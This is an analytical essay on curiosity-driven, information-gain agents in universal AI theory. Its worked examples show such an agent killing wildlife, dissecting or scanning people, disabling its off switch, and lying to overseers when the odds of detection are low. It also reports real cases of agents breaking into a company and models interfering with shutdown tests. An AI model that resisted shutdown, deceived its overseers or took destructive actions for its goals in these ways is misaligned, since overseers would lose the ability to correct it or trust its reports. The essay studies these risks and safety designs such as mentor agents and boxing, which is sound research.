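Several readers questioned the theorem in an online discussion, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and Cohen replied to them.

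One reader asked why the paper recommended more research on "parenting" artificial agents instead of replacing asymptotic optimality with Bayes-optimality, AIXI's standard of doing as well as possible according to one's prior. Cohen answered that parenting would be a way to help a Bayes-optimal agent. How much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning against safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that it will find the right balance. A trusted parent might be able to guide it to situations where the trade-off is less severe.

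Another reader objected that the theorem concerns agents that must do well in any possible universe, including one where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the reader argued, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. His example was slowing science in certain areas in case a discovery turns out to be disastrous.

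The objection does identify what the proof depends on. The agent makes a fourth attempt only because its guarantee must hold in a world where that attempt succeeds. If a designer leaves all such worlds out of the agent's hypotheses, the agent no longer has to keep trying. But the designer has to know in advance which experiments are pointless, and if one of the excluded worlds is the real one, the agent loses its guarantee.

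A third reader concluded that even the weak guarantee is too strong a requirement and asked what could replace it, besides going back to maximizing expected utility. Cohen said he didn't think there was a good answer and suggested only the paper's own alternative, in which the agent leaves exploration to a mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor. The reader proposed comparing an agent only with policies too simple to contain the best answer, but couldn't find a suitable class. Under a broad restriction, such as allowing only fast algorithms, the class would still include one that picks the best answer by luck.

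## Would it carry out destructive experiments?

A knowledge-seeking agent ignores harm to others, so its only reason to spare a forest or a town from a destructive experiment is what it still expects to learn by leaving it intact.

### What watching cannot settle

Suppose that on a remote island, young trees do well in years when there are many wolves. The wolves may be protecting the trees by eating deer, or some condition that the agent can't measure may help both wolves and trees. An information-seeking agent gives the two explanations equal weight. Both predict the same records of wolves, deer and trees as long as nobody interferes, so the agent can't tell which is right by watching, however long it watches. If it kills the wolves, the young trees will die under the first explanation and survive under the second, so the experiment yields 1 bit of information.

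Such an experiment sometimes happens naturally. If a disease has a 2% chance each year of wiping out the wolves, an agent that waits for it will get its answer after 50 years on average. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, waiting is worth 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for killing the wolves now.

The agent could also interfere without destroying anything. Keeping the wolves in an enclosure for a few years and then releasing them would answer the question just as well. The agent would choose the enclosure if it expected to learn something else from living wolves. Otherwise it would have no reason to prefer the enclosure, which would be worth only 0.95 bits if catching the wolves took a year longer than shooting them.

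The guarantee that Orseau and colleagues proved for actions not taken does not by itself make such experiments unnecessary, because it depends on the agent pursuing informative plans like this one. The agent can leave the wolves alone if other evidence has already answered the question, perhaps from a second island that lost its wolves. If nothing else can answer it, killing the wolves remains an informative plan.

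### Harm that costs the agent nothing

Without a reward, people also lose one way of correcting the agent. They could give AIXI a low reward for killing the wolves, which would give it a reason not to do anything similar again. A knowledge-seeking agent treats a complaint as one more observation. It may learn something about people from the complaint, but it learns nothing from one it can already predict.

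In his interview with MIRI, Orseau discussed several dangers to the agent, including addiction to noise, traps and hackers who tamper with its memory, but he didn't discuss what its experiments might do to people. Ring and Orseau remark that the threat of its own death makes the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous". Such an agent would be careful with an experiment that might damage its code, but not with one that killed wolves without endangering the agent.

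An agent that kills the wolves to find out what happens is working as designed. Orseau gave it the goal of exploring its world entirely, which includes finding out what an island is like without wolves.

### Watching an island or taking it apart

Suppose the agent could dismantle the whole island by dissecting every animal, cutting up every tree and sifting the soil. This would yield 30 bits at once and leave nothing to study. Watching would yield 4 bits in the first year, then 10% less each year than the year before, for a total of 40 bits. The table assumes that the agent learns different things from watching and dismantling, so dismantling still yields 30 bits after years of watching.

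| Plan | Total gain (bits) | Value with a discount factor of 0.95 (bits) | Left for later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle now | 30 | 30 | Nothing |
| Watch forever | 40 | 27.6 | The whole island |
| Watch for ten years, then dismantle | 56.1 | 39.8 | Nothing |

An agent can watch first and dismantle later, which is better for it than watching forever or dismantling now. If it had to choose between those two, it would watch if it didn't discount future gains, and dismantle if it discounted them by 5% a year.

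If the agent postpones the dismantling by a year, it loses 5% of 30 bits, or 1.5 bits. Each of the first ten years of watching yields more than that, so the agent waits ten years. It then dismantles the island, giving up 13.9 bits that it could have collected slowly by continuing to watch. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would wait 25 years, but in both cases it destroys the island's wildlife once watching becomes too slow a way to learn.

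The result would be different if watching a system could eventually reveal everything that dismantling it could. Dismantling would then only save time, which wouldn't benefit an agent that didn't discount future information. The argument for destruction is therefore strongest where the inside of a system contains facts that its ordinary behavior never reveals.

### Larger instruments

Once the agent has answered the easy questions, the remaining hypotheses make very similar predictions. If one hypothesis gives a detector a 50% chance of registering a particle and an equally likely one gives it 60%, the agent expects to gain 0.0073 bits from each reading. If the second hypothesis gives it 51% instead, the expected gain falls to 0.000072 bits. The agent then needs about a hundred times as many readings to become equally sure, so it has a use for a hundred times as many detectors.

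Detectors take metal, land and energy that people may already be using. The agent will spend years building them without learning anything in the meantime if its horizon is long enough, just as it was willing to walk to the laboratory instead of using a test strip. It has no reason to leave people enough to live on unless it expects to learn more from them than from what it could build with those resources.

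An exact knowledge-seeking agent already has unlimited computing power, so more processors wouldn't help it. A limited one could learn more from its data by computing for longer, so it would have a use for other people's computers. Agents with quite different goals may also seek information by harmful means. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the evaluation organization METR and of Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed driven mainly to understand how an automated test scored them. They wanted a passing score, however, and were not information-gain maximizers.

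### Would it spare people because they are interesting?

A knowledge-seeking agent can also expect to learn more by leaving things alone, because living people and intact ecosystems keep producing new things to learn. Elon Musk relied on this idea when he presented his company xAI in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his claim that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes remarks in which he expected such an AI to favor humanity because a world with people is much more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

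According to Gizmodo, Musk later gave a more specific reason. He said an AI that tries to understand the universe will want to know where humanity will go, so it would care about "propagating humanity into the future".

Musk didn't define curiosity mathematically, and a model that xAI trained to be curious would not be Orseau's agent. However, the information-seeking agent is a useful test of Musk's claim because curiosity is its only motive.

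The mathematics gives some support to the later version of the argument. Suppose the agent's hypotheses make different predictions about what people will do over the next century. If it kills everyone, it can never observe which hypothesis was right about what people would have done. It loses all the information it could have gained by watching them, and it counts that loss against killing them.

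But Musk compares Earth only with Mars, and the agent has other options. Suppose a town yields 2 bits a day, and the agent could replace it with an instrument that yields 3. The agent will replace the town, even though the town is more interesting than empty ground, which would yield nothing. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection to xAI's plan. It argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths.

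### Kept alive, but not free

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that this rarely ends well for the flies. He agreed with Musk that programming one culture's morality into an AI is troubling. He also called understanding the universe an admirable goal, but objected to making it the whole plan for safety.

Alexander argued that even if the AI found people interesting, it might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep them in tanks and prod them to see what happens. An information-seeking agent could have a reason to do this. People who choose different diets also differ in ways that an observer can't measure, so a link between one diet and better health may have several explanations. An agent could tell these apart by assigning diets at random. It would then keep its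 subjects alive but take away their choices, because free choice makes the evidence harder to interpret.

The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* adds that such an AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture. An information-seeking agent does not value suffering for its own sake, and would lose interest in any method whose effects it could predict, but it could harm people while learning to predict them.

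Information gain also protects individuals much less than it protects humanity as a whole. Suppose the agent wants to know what share of people a drug would harm, and initially considers every share equally likely. The first person it tests has an expected gain of 0.28 bits about this share, and the 1,001st only about 0.0007. Each person also has unique memories and habits, so the agent could still learn something from each one. But it could lose a few thousand people and still learn almost everything about human beings in general.

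Alexander suggests that instead of leaving society intact, the AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest. He also expects it to lose interest in its subject. He writes that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of contented rats, but once they knew the result, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

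### Recordings and replacements

Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations based on the scans. He thought it would later lose interest in intelligent life and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. For an information-seeking agent, the outcome depends on how much the scans capture and how patient the agent is.

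Suppose a town would yield 1 bit a year for the next hundred years if the agent left it alone, and a scan that killed the inhabitants would yield 60 of those 100 bits immediately. An agent that didn't discount would leave the town alone, provided it had no better use for the site. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, watching the town for a century is worth 19.9 bits, so the agent would scan it.

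A limited agent might learn something from running the simulations, but the exact agent would learn nothing, just as it would learn nothing from a game it had written. Either agent would need the original people only to learn whatever the scan had missed.

The agent could also look for something more informative than people. Alexander asks whether, after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, it would replace humanity with sentient lizard-people. It would if creating them offered more information than continuing to watch people and there wasn't room for both.

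The agent might also be most interested in parts of humanity that people care little about. Alexander imagines that the most complex thing about people is how their fingerprints form, while their food culture can be explained by a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. The numbers in his example are fanciful, but information gain gives the agent no reason to preserve the parts of life that people value most.

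### Where curiosity does protect

Some of Alexander's other examples don't apply to the information-seeking agent. He imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and therefore destroys the solar system, since it can be certain about empty space. An agent that tried to minimize its uncertainty might do this. The information-seeking agent would learn nothing from doing so, because it could predict the emptiness in advance, and it would lose everything it could have discovered.

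Orseau told MIRI that he and his colleagues had shown that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to actions such as jumping into a trap where every observation is the same. It would not burn down a forest just because ashes are easier to describe than trees. He was correcting a similar misunderstanding, that the agent's goal is to be able to predict all its possible futures. An agent with that goal might jump into the trap, because its predictions would then be perfect.

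Alexander also suggests that a curious AI might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are by some measures. This is a valid concern about the entropy-seeking agent, but the information-seeking agent prefers people to noise as long as it can still learn something from them.

These distinctions help only if developers can build an agent that pursues the right measure, which Alexander doubts. Training would reward behavior that looks curious, such as uncovering hidden Mayan cities or sending probes to Neptune's moons. But an AI that wanted to learn about these places might behave the same way during training as one that wanted an empty, perfectly known solar system. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* likewise argues that giving an AI maximal curiosity is about as difficult as giving it good values.

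The agent also has reason to be careful with something unique that it doesn't yet know how to study well. Archaeologists often leave part of a site undisturbed so that later researchers can excavate it with better methods. Suppose excavating a site now would yield 5 bits, and excavating it with better methods in ten years would yield 8. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 7.2 bits, so the agent leaves the site alone. With a factor of 0.95, waiting is worth 4.8 bits, so it digs now. An agent that knows little about people and has no way to replace them would have the same reason to wait.

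A limited agent might have a reason to leave some people free. Unlike the exact agent, which starts with every computable hypothesis, it may need people to suggest explanations or invent instruments, and people kept in tanks would probably do this badly. That would protect scientists and the people they depended on until the agent could build machines that did the same work with fewer resources.

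## Would it resist being switched off, and deceive people to avoid it?

A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing while it is off, so a permanent shutdown that it can already predict has no value to it. No other plan can have less value, because expected information gain is never negative. The agent therefore prefers to stay on if it expects to learn anything by doing so, and is otherwise indifferent.

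How much effort the agent would put into avoiding being switched off depends on how much information it stands to lose. Suppose it learns 1 bit a day, has a daily discount factor of 0.99, and faces a 1% chance every evening that its operators will switch it off permanently. Its expected discounted future information is then about 50 bits, or 100 if it disables the switch. The agent would spend up to 34 days disabling the switch, even if it learned nothing in that time and faced the same risk every evening. If disabling the switch took only a moment, but the operators would switch the agent off at once if they noticed, it would try as long as the chance of being noticed was below about 50%.

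The agent's choices don't depend on the scale of its information gains, so it would work just as hard to stay on after learning nearly everything.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau studied this incentive in their model of a "mortal" agent, whose code the environment can rewrite. Each observation includes the code's current text, and a rewrite can turn the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

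According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose that whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent will never take that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless. AIXI stops choosing "down" in the same way.

According to Statement 6, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can turn into a survival agent. The box can supply the maximum reward at every step while the agent's code is running. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simplified case where the agent already knows its environment and the simpleton is the only program that could replace it.

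The knowledge-seeking agent has no such unlimited supply, and according to Statement 7 it can't be reduced to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If an agent sees only predictable zeros once its code is modified, it needs intact code to be surprised. But intact code doesn't guarantee surprises, so this agent's utility function differs from the survival agent's.

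The difference matters when safety and learning conflict. Suppose a sealed vault would protect the agent's code perfectly but contains nothing to learn. The survival agent would move in and stay, while the agent that learns 1 bit a day would stay outside, where its future is worth 50 bits despite the daily risk.

But Statement 7 doesn't make the agent easy to switch off. If the agent can protect its code without giving up much learning, it has the same reason to do so as the survival agent. Ring and Orseau mention that a goal-seeking agent could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment, and a knowledge-seeker could use any of these methods.

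### What is death worth?

A reward-seeker's attitude to death can depend on whether its rewards are positive or negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats death as missing probability, the chance that no further observation comes. The agent calculates value only from the observations it receives, so death counts as zero.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it puts all other outcomes below zero and makes death the best one. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and something better than zero is available. If all rewards are negative, it will take any action that kills it immediately. They tentatively suggest building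 agents that would destroy themselves once they became competent enough, though they warn that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

Information gain is never negative, so the information-seeking agent is among those that avoid death. But the utility of Ring and Orseau's early knowledge-seeker, −ρ(history), is always negative. If missing probability represented its death, dying would have a utility of zero, which is better than anything it could learn. Adding 1 to the utility would reverse this without changing how the agent ranks the histories in which it survives. Ring and Orseau's model avoids the problem because observations continue after the agent's code has changed.

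A designer could also make an information-seeking agent accept shutdown by subtracting 0.1 bits from its reward for every step it runs. It would then prefer to be off once it expected to learn less than 0.1 bits per step. It would still resist before that point, and information gain would no longer be its sole objective.

Death can instead be modelled as an endless series of blank observations. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-seeker behaves identically under both models if the blanks carry zero reward. This doesn't hold for knowledge-seeking agents, because the first blank can give them information. The table gives the expected score, in bits, for pressing each of three buttons once. If the agent survives, it always sees the same familiar observation.

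| Button | Information-seeking, missing probability | Information-seeking, blank observation | Entropy-seeking, missing probability | Entropy-seeking, blank observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches the agent off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a known 50% chance of switching it off | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Switches it off either always or never, with equal probability | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The information-seeking agent would learn which kind of button the last one is by pressing it. Under the blank-observation model, the agent gets credit for learning this even if the button switches it off, while under the missing-probability model it gets credit only if it survives. Under both models, an agent with nothing else to learn would press the button, so it can prefer to risk a shutdown it can't predict.

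The entropy-seeking agent also values the known 50% risk, because it can't predict whether it will survive. The normalization that Leike and Hutter use removes this attraction under the missing-probability model, but the normalized agent would then do nothing to prevent a random shutdown.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should represent death. They argue that treating it as a gap in the agent's predictions is just as natural, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. They point out that a designer who does treat it as death must assign a utility to every history that ends. For the early knowledge-seeker, an ended history could keep the last utility it reached. Dying would then never be better than continuing, since further observations can only discard more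 programs.

An agent may also underestimate the danger of being switched off. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that its operators have a 10% chance of switching it off at each step and that they never will. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the first possibility a probability of only 11%, even if that possibility is true. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for AIXI and similar Bayesian agents. Because the result is about the agent's beliefs, it would apply to a knowledge-seeker too. Such an agent would see less and less reason to guard against a random shutdown, but overhearing a plan to switch it off could still make it expect one.

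### When would it accept being switched off?

If the agent has exactly nothing left to learn, it is indifferent to shutdown, and its tie-breaking rule decides whether it blocks the switch.

A short horizon can also prevent resistance. An agent that looks six steps ahead will never start disabling the switch if that takes six steps, because everything it would learn afterward lies beyond its horizon. If its operators announce a shutdown ten steps in advance, it will ignore the announcement at first. As the shutdown gets closer, it will resist if it can do so quickly enough to learn something more within six steps.

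The agent may lose nothing from a temporary shutdown. Suppose it has nothing to learn until a comet arrives in 100 days, and studying the comet will yield 1 bit. If the agent takes one step a day and discounts by 0.99 for each step it runs, waiting awake is worth 0.37 bits. Sleeping until the comet arrives is worth a full bit, because no steps pass while the agent is off. It would accept the pause even if it thought it had only a 40% chance of being switched back on.

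If the agent instead discounts by calendar time, being switched off temporarily is worth no more to it than waiting, and any doubt that it will be restarted makes it resist. A pause during productive work also loses information. An agent whose future is worth 100 bits loses 9.6 bits from a ten-day pause.

Operators often pause a system in order to change it. A knowledge-seeking agent that judges changes by its current utility function, as Everitt and colleagues recommend, would welcome a pause to install better sensors. It would resist a pause to replace its objective if it expected to learn less afterward. Judging changes this way protects the agent from harmful self-modification, but it also makes the agent harder for people to correct.

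**Successors.** An agent scored on its history has no reason to object to being replaced by a better system that takes over its sensors and its record of the past, because the same history continues. If the successor instead starts from scratch in another laboratory, its discoveries won't enter the old agent's history, so the old agent may have a reason to resist.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes a system whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge. The system gives its own survival no weight, so it would support a successor that served this goal better. It might still resist a shutdown it considered unjustified if the goal would suffer. The information-seeking agent cares about its own knowledge, not humanity's, so it would make way for an unrelated successor only if "its" history were defined more broadly.

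The early knowledge-seeker would also accept the Simpleton Gambit, giving up its intelligence, if that brought it enough new observations. Orseau and Ring (2011) argue in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* that it would do so once it had discarded almost every program it could test in its present form. People might therefore be able to disarm it by promising it plenty of new data, if it believed them. The survival agent always refuses the gambit because it would lose its original code.

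### When would it lie?

What anyone else believes doesn't enter into the agent's information gain, so honesty has only instrumental value to it.

Suppose the agent is planning a dangerous experiment, and its overseers ask whether it is. If it admits this, there is a 30% chance that they will switch it off. If it lies, there is a 5% chance that they will find out, in which case they will certainly switch it off. If the agent expects to gain 100 bits of information by staying on, telling the truth is worth 70 bits on average and lying is worth 95, so it lies. If the overseers had a 40% chance of catching the lie, lying would be worth only 60 bits, and the agent would tell the truth.

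Honesty can also bring the agent more information, because people supply it with data and instruments. Suppose the agent expects to gain 100 bits, 40 of which depend on its colleagues' help. Telling the truth carries a 10% risk of shutdown, while lying carries a 30% risk that colleagues will find out and withdraw their help. The agent then expects 90 bits if it tells the truth and 88 if it lies. But if it found another source for half of what its colleagues provide, it would expect 94 bits from lying, and so it would lie.

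A long record of honest answers is therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be honest, because the agent may have told the truth only when lying offered no advantage. It also may not need to practice lying, because the information-seeking agent's guarantee about predicting the results of actions it doesn't take covers how its overseers would react to a lie.

A system can deceive people to avoid being switched off without saying anything false. *Existential Indifference* predicts that, under the standard theory of self-preservation, a system devoted to human knowledge would make itself seem more indispensable than it is, withhold information that made it easier to replace, and encourage people to depend on it. A knowledge-seeker could have the same reasons to do this.

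A knowledge-seeking agent would still have reasons to deceive people even if it faced no threat of shutdown. *Existential Indifference* acknowledges that even a system indifferent to its own survival might deceive people if its goal were slightly wrong. If overseers would let the knowledge-seeker run but forbid it to kill the wolves on the island, it could gain by hiding its plan to kill them. It might also deceive people as part of an experiment, for example by telling two groups different false stories to compare their reactions. Psychologists sometimes mislead participants too, because people behave differently when they know what a study is about.

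### Do most goals favor staying on?

The knowledge-seeker is one case of a more general theory, which *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. He argued that goal-directed systems would develop four subgoals whatever their main goal was: becoming more efficient, protecting their main goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

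Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the idea precise in 2021. Suppose an agent must choose one of four states, one of which is "off", and stay there forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues proved, much more generally, that if one choice leads to at least as many possible futures as another, it is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. Shutdown leads to only one future, so most rearrangements favor avoiding it.

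Their theorem applies when each state has a fixed reward. It doesn't directly cover the knowledge-seeker, because the information gained in a state depends on what the agent already knows when it gets there. But the argument at the start of this section doesn't depend on counting reward functions, because it concerns one known objective.

A pure knowledge-seeker has only one goal, so it has no others to weigh against self-preservation, and several objections to the general theory don't apply to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that something can be useful for a goal without an agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's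 goals without serving the whole set.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid extreme readings of their instructions. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. A knowledge-seeker might be able to predict those reasons perfectly, but its objective wouldn't make it act on them.

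Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. A person who values helping an old lady across the street is unlikely to rob her just because a rearrangement of his values would favor robbery. This is a serious problem for predictions about agents with unknown goals, but a knowledge-seeking agent's goal is specified.

In his "Dreamland" example, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep forever. By the same counting argument, most reward functions should now favor entering Dreamland, although it is hardly different from being off. He concludes that either the threat is easy to fix or the counting method is unreliable. A knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't care how many states Dreamland had. Once it could predict them all, they would be worth no more to it than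 being off. But it would enter willingly if Dreamland kept offering it more to learn than the outside world did.

The strongest objection here is that an agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity, for example by persuading its operators or hiding a copy of its code. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A knowledge-seeker would lose whatever it could have learned from free people. How far it would go to disempower people therefore depends on how much they threaten its learning and how much they add to it.

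A trained approximation might also resist shutdown because it has come to value staying on for its own sake, and it would then resist even with nothing left to learn. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a similar error, in which a system that is supposed to shut down mistakenly treats steps toward shutting down as rewarding in themselves. It may then stay on to keep collecting the reward for those steps. In shutdown tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with attempts to turn them off, but their developers had not trained them to maximize information gain alone.

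## Can information gain be used safely inside a larger system?

A designer can keep information gain but limit what it controls. For example, information gain might determine only when an agent asks for help, or which experiments a system suggests to people. Each limit removes some of the dangers of a pure knowledge-seeker but also leaves some things unlearned.

### Restricted experiments and restricted questions

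The simplest limit is to give the agent a fixed list of permitted experiments and have it pick the most informative one. If the list for the wolf island includes the enclosure experiment but not killing the wolves, the agent can still find out whether the wolves protect the trees. It misses that bit of information only if no permitted experiment can distinguish the two explanations.

The list of permitted actions has to cover everything the agent does, because an agent restricted only in its experiments could still disable its off switch. Checking each action separately isn't enough, because two harmless chemicals may be dangerous when mixed, and twenty permitted actions can form 3.2 million sequences of five.

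An agent can also learn its list from a person. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has seen a mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent loses only a finite amount of reward in total compared with the best policy. But Kosoy's result concerns worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, and in a richer world the same state may never come up twice.

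Other researchers allow only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state. This keeps the agent from falling off cliffs or going through one-way doors, provided it can predict them. It keeps the agent from releasing a foreign fish into a lake only if "state" includes the lake and not just the agent's own position. It also forbids much ordinary science, such as burning a sample to analyze it, because the experiments can't be undone.

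A more flexible limit is to penalize the agent for irreversible change. In the earlier island example, an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 watches the wildlife for ten years and then dismantles everything to gain 30 bits. If the designer subtracts 25 bits for the loss, dismantling still yields a net gain of 5 bits, so the agent waits 27 years and then does it anyway. Only a penalty of at least 30 bits prevents the dismantling.

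If the agent's prior has finite entropy, a penalty larger than that entropy outweighs everything the agent can expect to learn, but only when the damage is certain. A 1% risk of a 25-bit penalty counts for 0.25 bits, so the agent will accept it for any larger gain. The designer must also decide whose changes count. An agent penalized for irreversible changes regardless of who causes them has a reason to stop people from building houses.

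Finally, the designer can reward information gain only on chosen questions, as some training programs for language models do when they measure gain against a known answer. An agent that gets credit only for learning what is in the jar has no reason to learn about wolves. But this doesn't restrict the agent's methods. If the question is what share of people a drug would harm, the agent still gains information by testing the drug on people who haven't agreed to it.

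The agent also always has some reason to avoid shutdown, because noisy tests never settle a question completely. A stopping rule would help. If information gains stopped counting once the agent's uncertainty fell below 0.01 bits, it would become indifferent to shutdown after four test strips that all indicated salt, but not before. However, it would then have no reason to study surprises, such as a mold in the jar that killed bacteria.

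### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. They then designed Mentee, an agent for when a designer can't foresee every danger but knows someone who can avoid them. Mentee seeks reward and never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets that person, its mentor, choose. Expected information gain determines how likely it is that the mentor chooses.

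Mentee has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about the mentor's policy. To judge a period of guidance, it predicts what the mentor would do and what would happen as a result, and calculates how much it would expect to learn about both. Let G(m, k) be the gain it expected k steps ago from the next m steps of guidance. The probability of handing over is then

Σₘ Σₖ [1 ÷ (m² × (m + 1))] × the smaller of 1 and (η ÷ m) × G(m, k)

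where k runs from 0 to m − 1 and η is a constant that the designer chooses. As in Inq's very similar formula, the first factor keeps the total from exceeding 1. Because the formula includes recent values of G, a period of guidance that was worth starting remains likely to continue.

If η is 0.1 and the expected gain is 1 bit per step for guidance of every length, Mentee has a 10% chance of handing over. If the expected gain falls to 0.01 bits per step, the chance falls to 0.1%.

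Inq calculates the gain from the most informative expedition it can find, even a deadly one, while Mentee calculates the gain from what the mentor would probably do. A deadly experiment therefore adds almost nothing to the probability if Mentee is nearly sure the mentor would avoid it.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results for Mentee, assuming that its horizon is bounded, its priors have finite entropy, and its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. First, the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor falls to zero, for the same reason that Inq's exploration does. Second, Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. By then Mentee can accurately predict the results of following the mentor, so it would copy the mentor if it expected that to bring more reward. An agent that always deferred would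 also match the mentor, but it could never do better and would take up all of the mentor's time.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on 10-by-10 grids in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. Entering a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. An agent that entered ten new cells at random would have had an 11% chance of missing every trap. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random.

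Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than BayesExp, Inq, the Thompson sampling agent and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps, with a reported margin of 2.5 percentage points. The other agents explored until they fell into traps.

This test favors Mentee. Its mentor knew every danger in advance, which a human mentor rarely does. Mentee's prior also gave each cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, so while pursuing reward, it had good reason to stay on cells the mentor had already crossed. The experiment doesn't show how Mentee would handle a danger it considered very unlikely.

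Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is trustworthy. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward. For example, after learning that several valves are harmless, it might infer that a valve the mentor never touched is harmless too, and open it. Its pursuit of reward also gives it an incentive to wirehead.

Mentee gives up the information-seeking agent's guarantee about actions not taken. It is guaranteed to learn to predict the results of its own policy and the mentor's, but it may never learn the results of actions that neither of them tries.

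### BoMAI

A farsighted reward-seeker like Mentee may gain by changing the world outside its task, for example by seizing control of its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent designed without this motive, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. There is also a time limit.

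BoMAI plans only for the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over. By then BoMAI has received all the reward it was planning for, so it has no reason to gain power or resources outside the room or to prevent its own shutdown after the episode.

When BoMAI explores, a second person, the mentor, chooses its actions for a whole episode, so BoMAI never designs exploratory experiments, including dangerous ones. The probability that the mentor takes over is η times the expected information gain, capped at 1. If η is 0.1, that probability is 20% for an expected gain of 2 bits and 0.5% for 0.05 bits.

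Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, which is at most

η × entropy of the prior ÷ prior weight of the truth

where "the truth" means the true environment and the mentor's true policy together. With η at 0.1, an entropy of 20 bits and a prior weight of 1/1,000, the limit is 2,000. An episode with a 10% chance of mentorship adds 0.01 to the sum, so the theorem would allow up to 200,000 such episodes. People could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

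Like Mentee, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor if the truth is among its hypotheses. Whether it stays uninterested in the outside world depends on what it believes determines its reward. Its reward could be the number the operator enters in one world model and, in another, the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the episode. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But under the second, BoMAI might benefit from tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the stored number.

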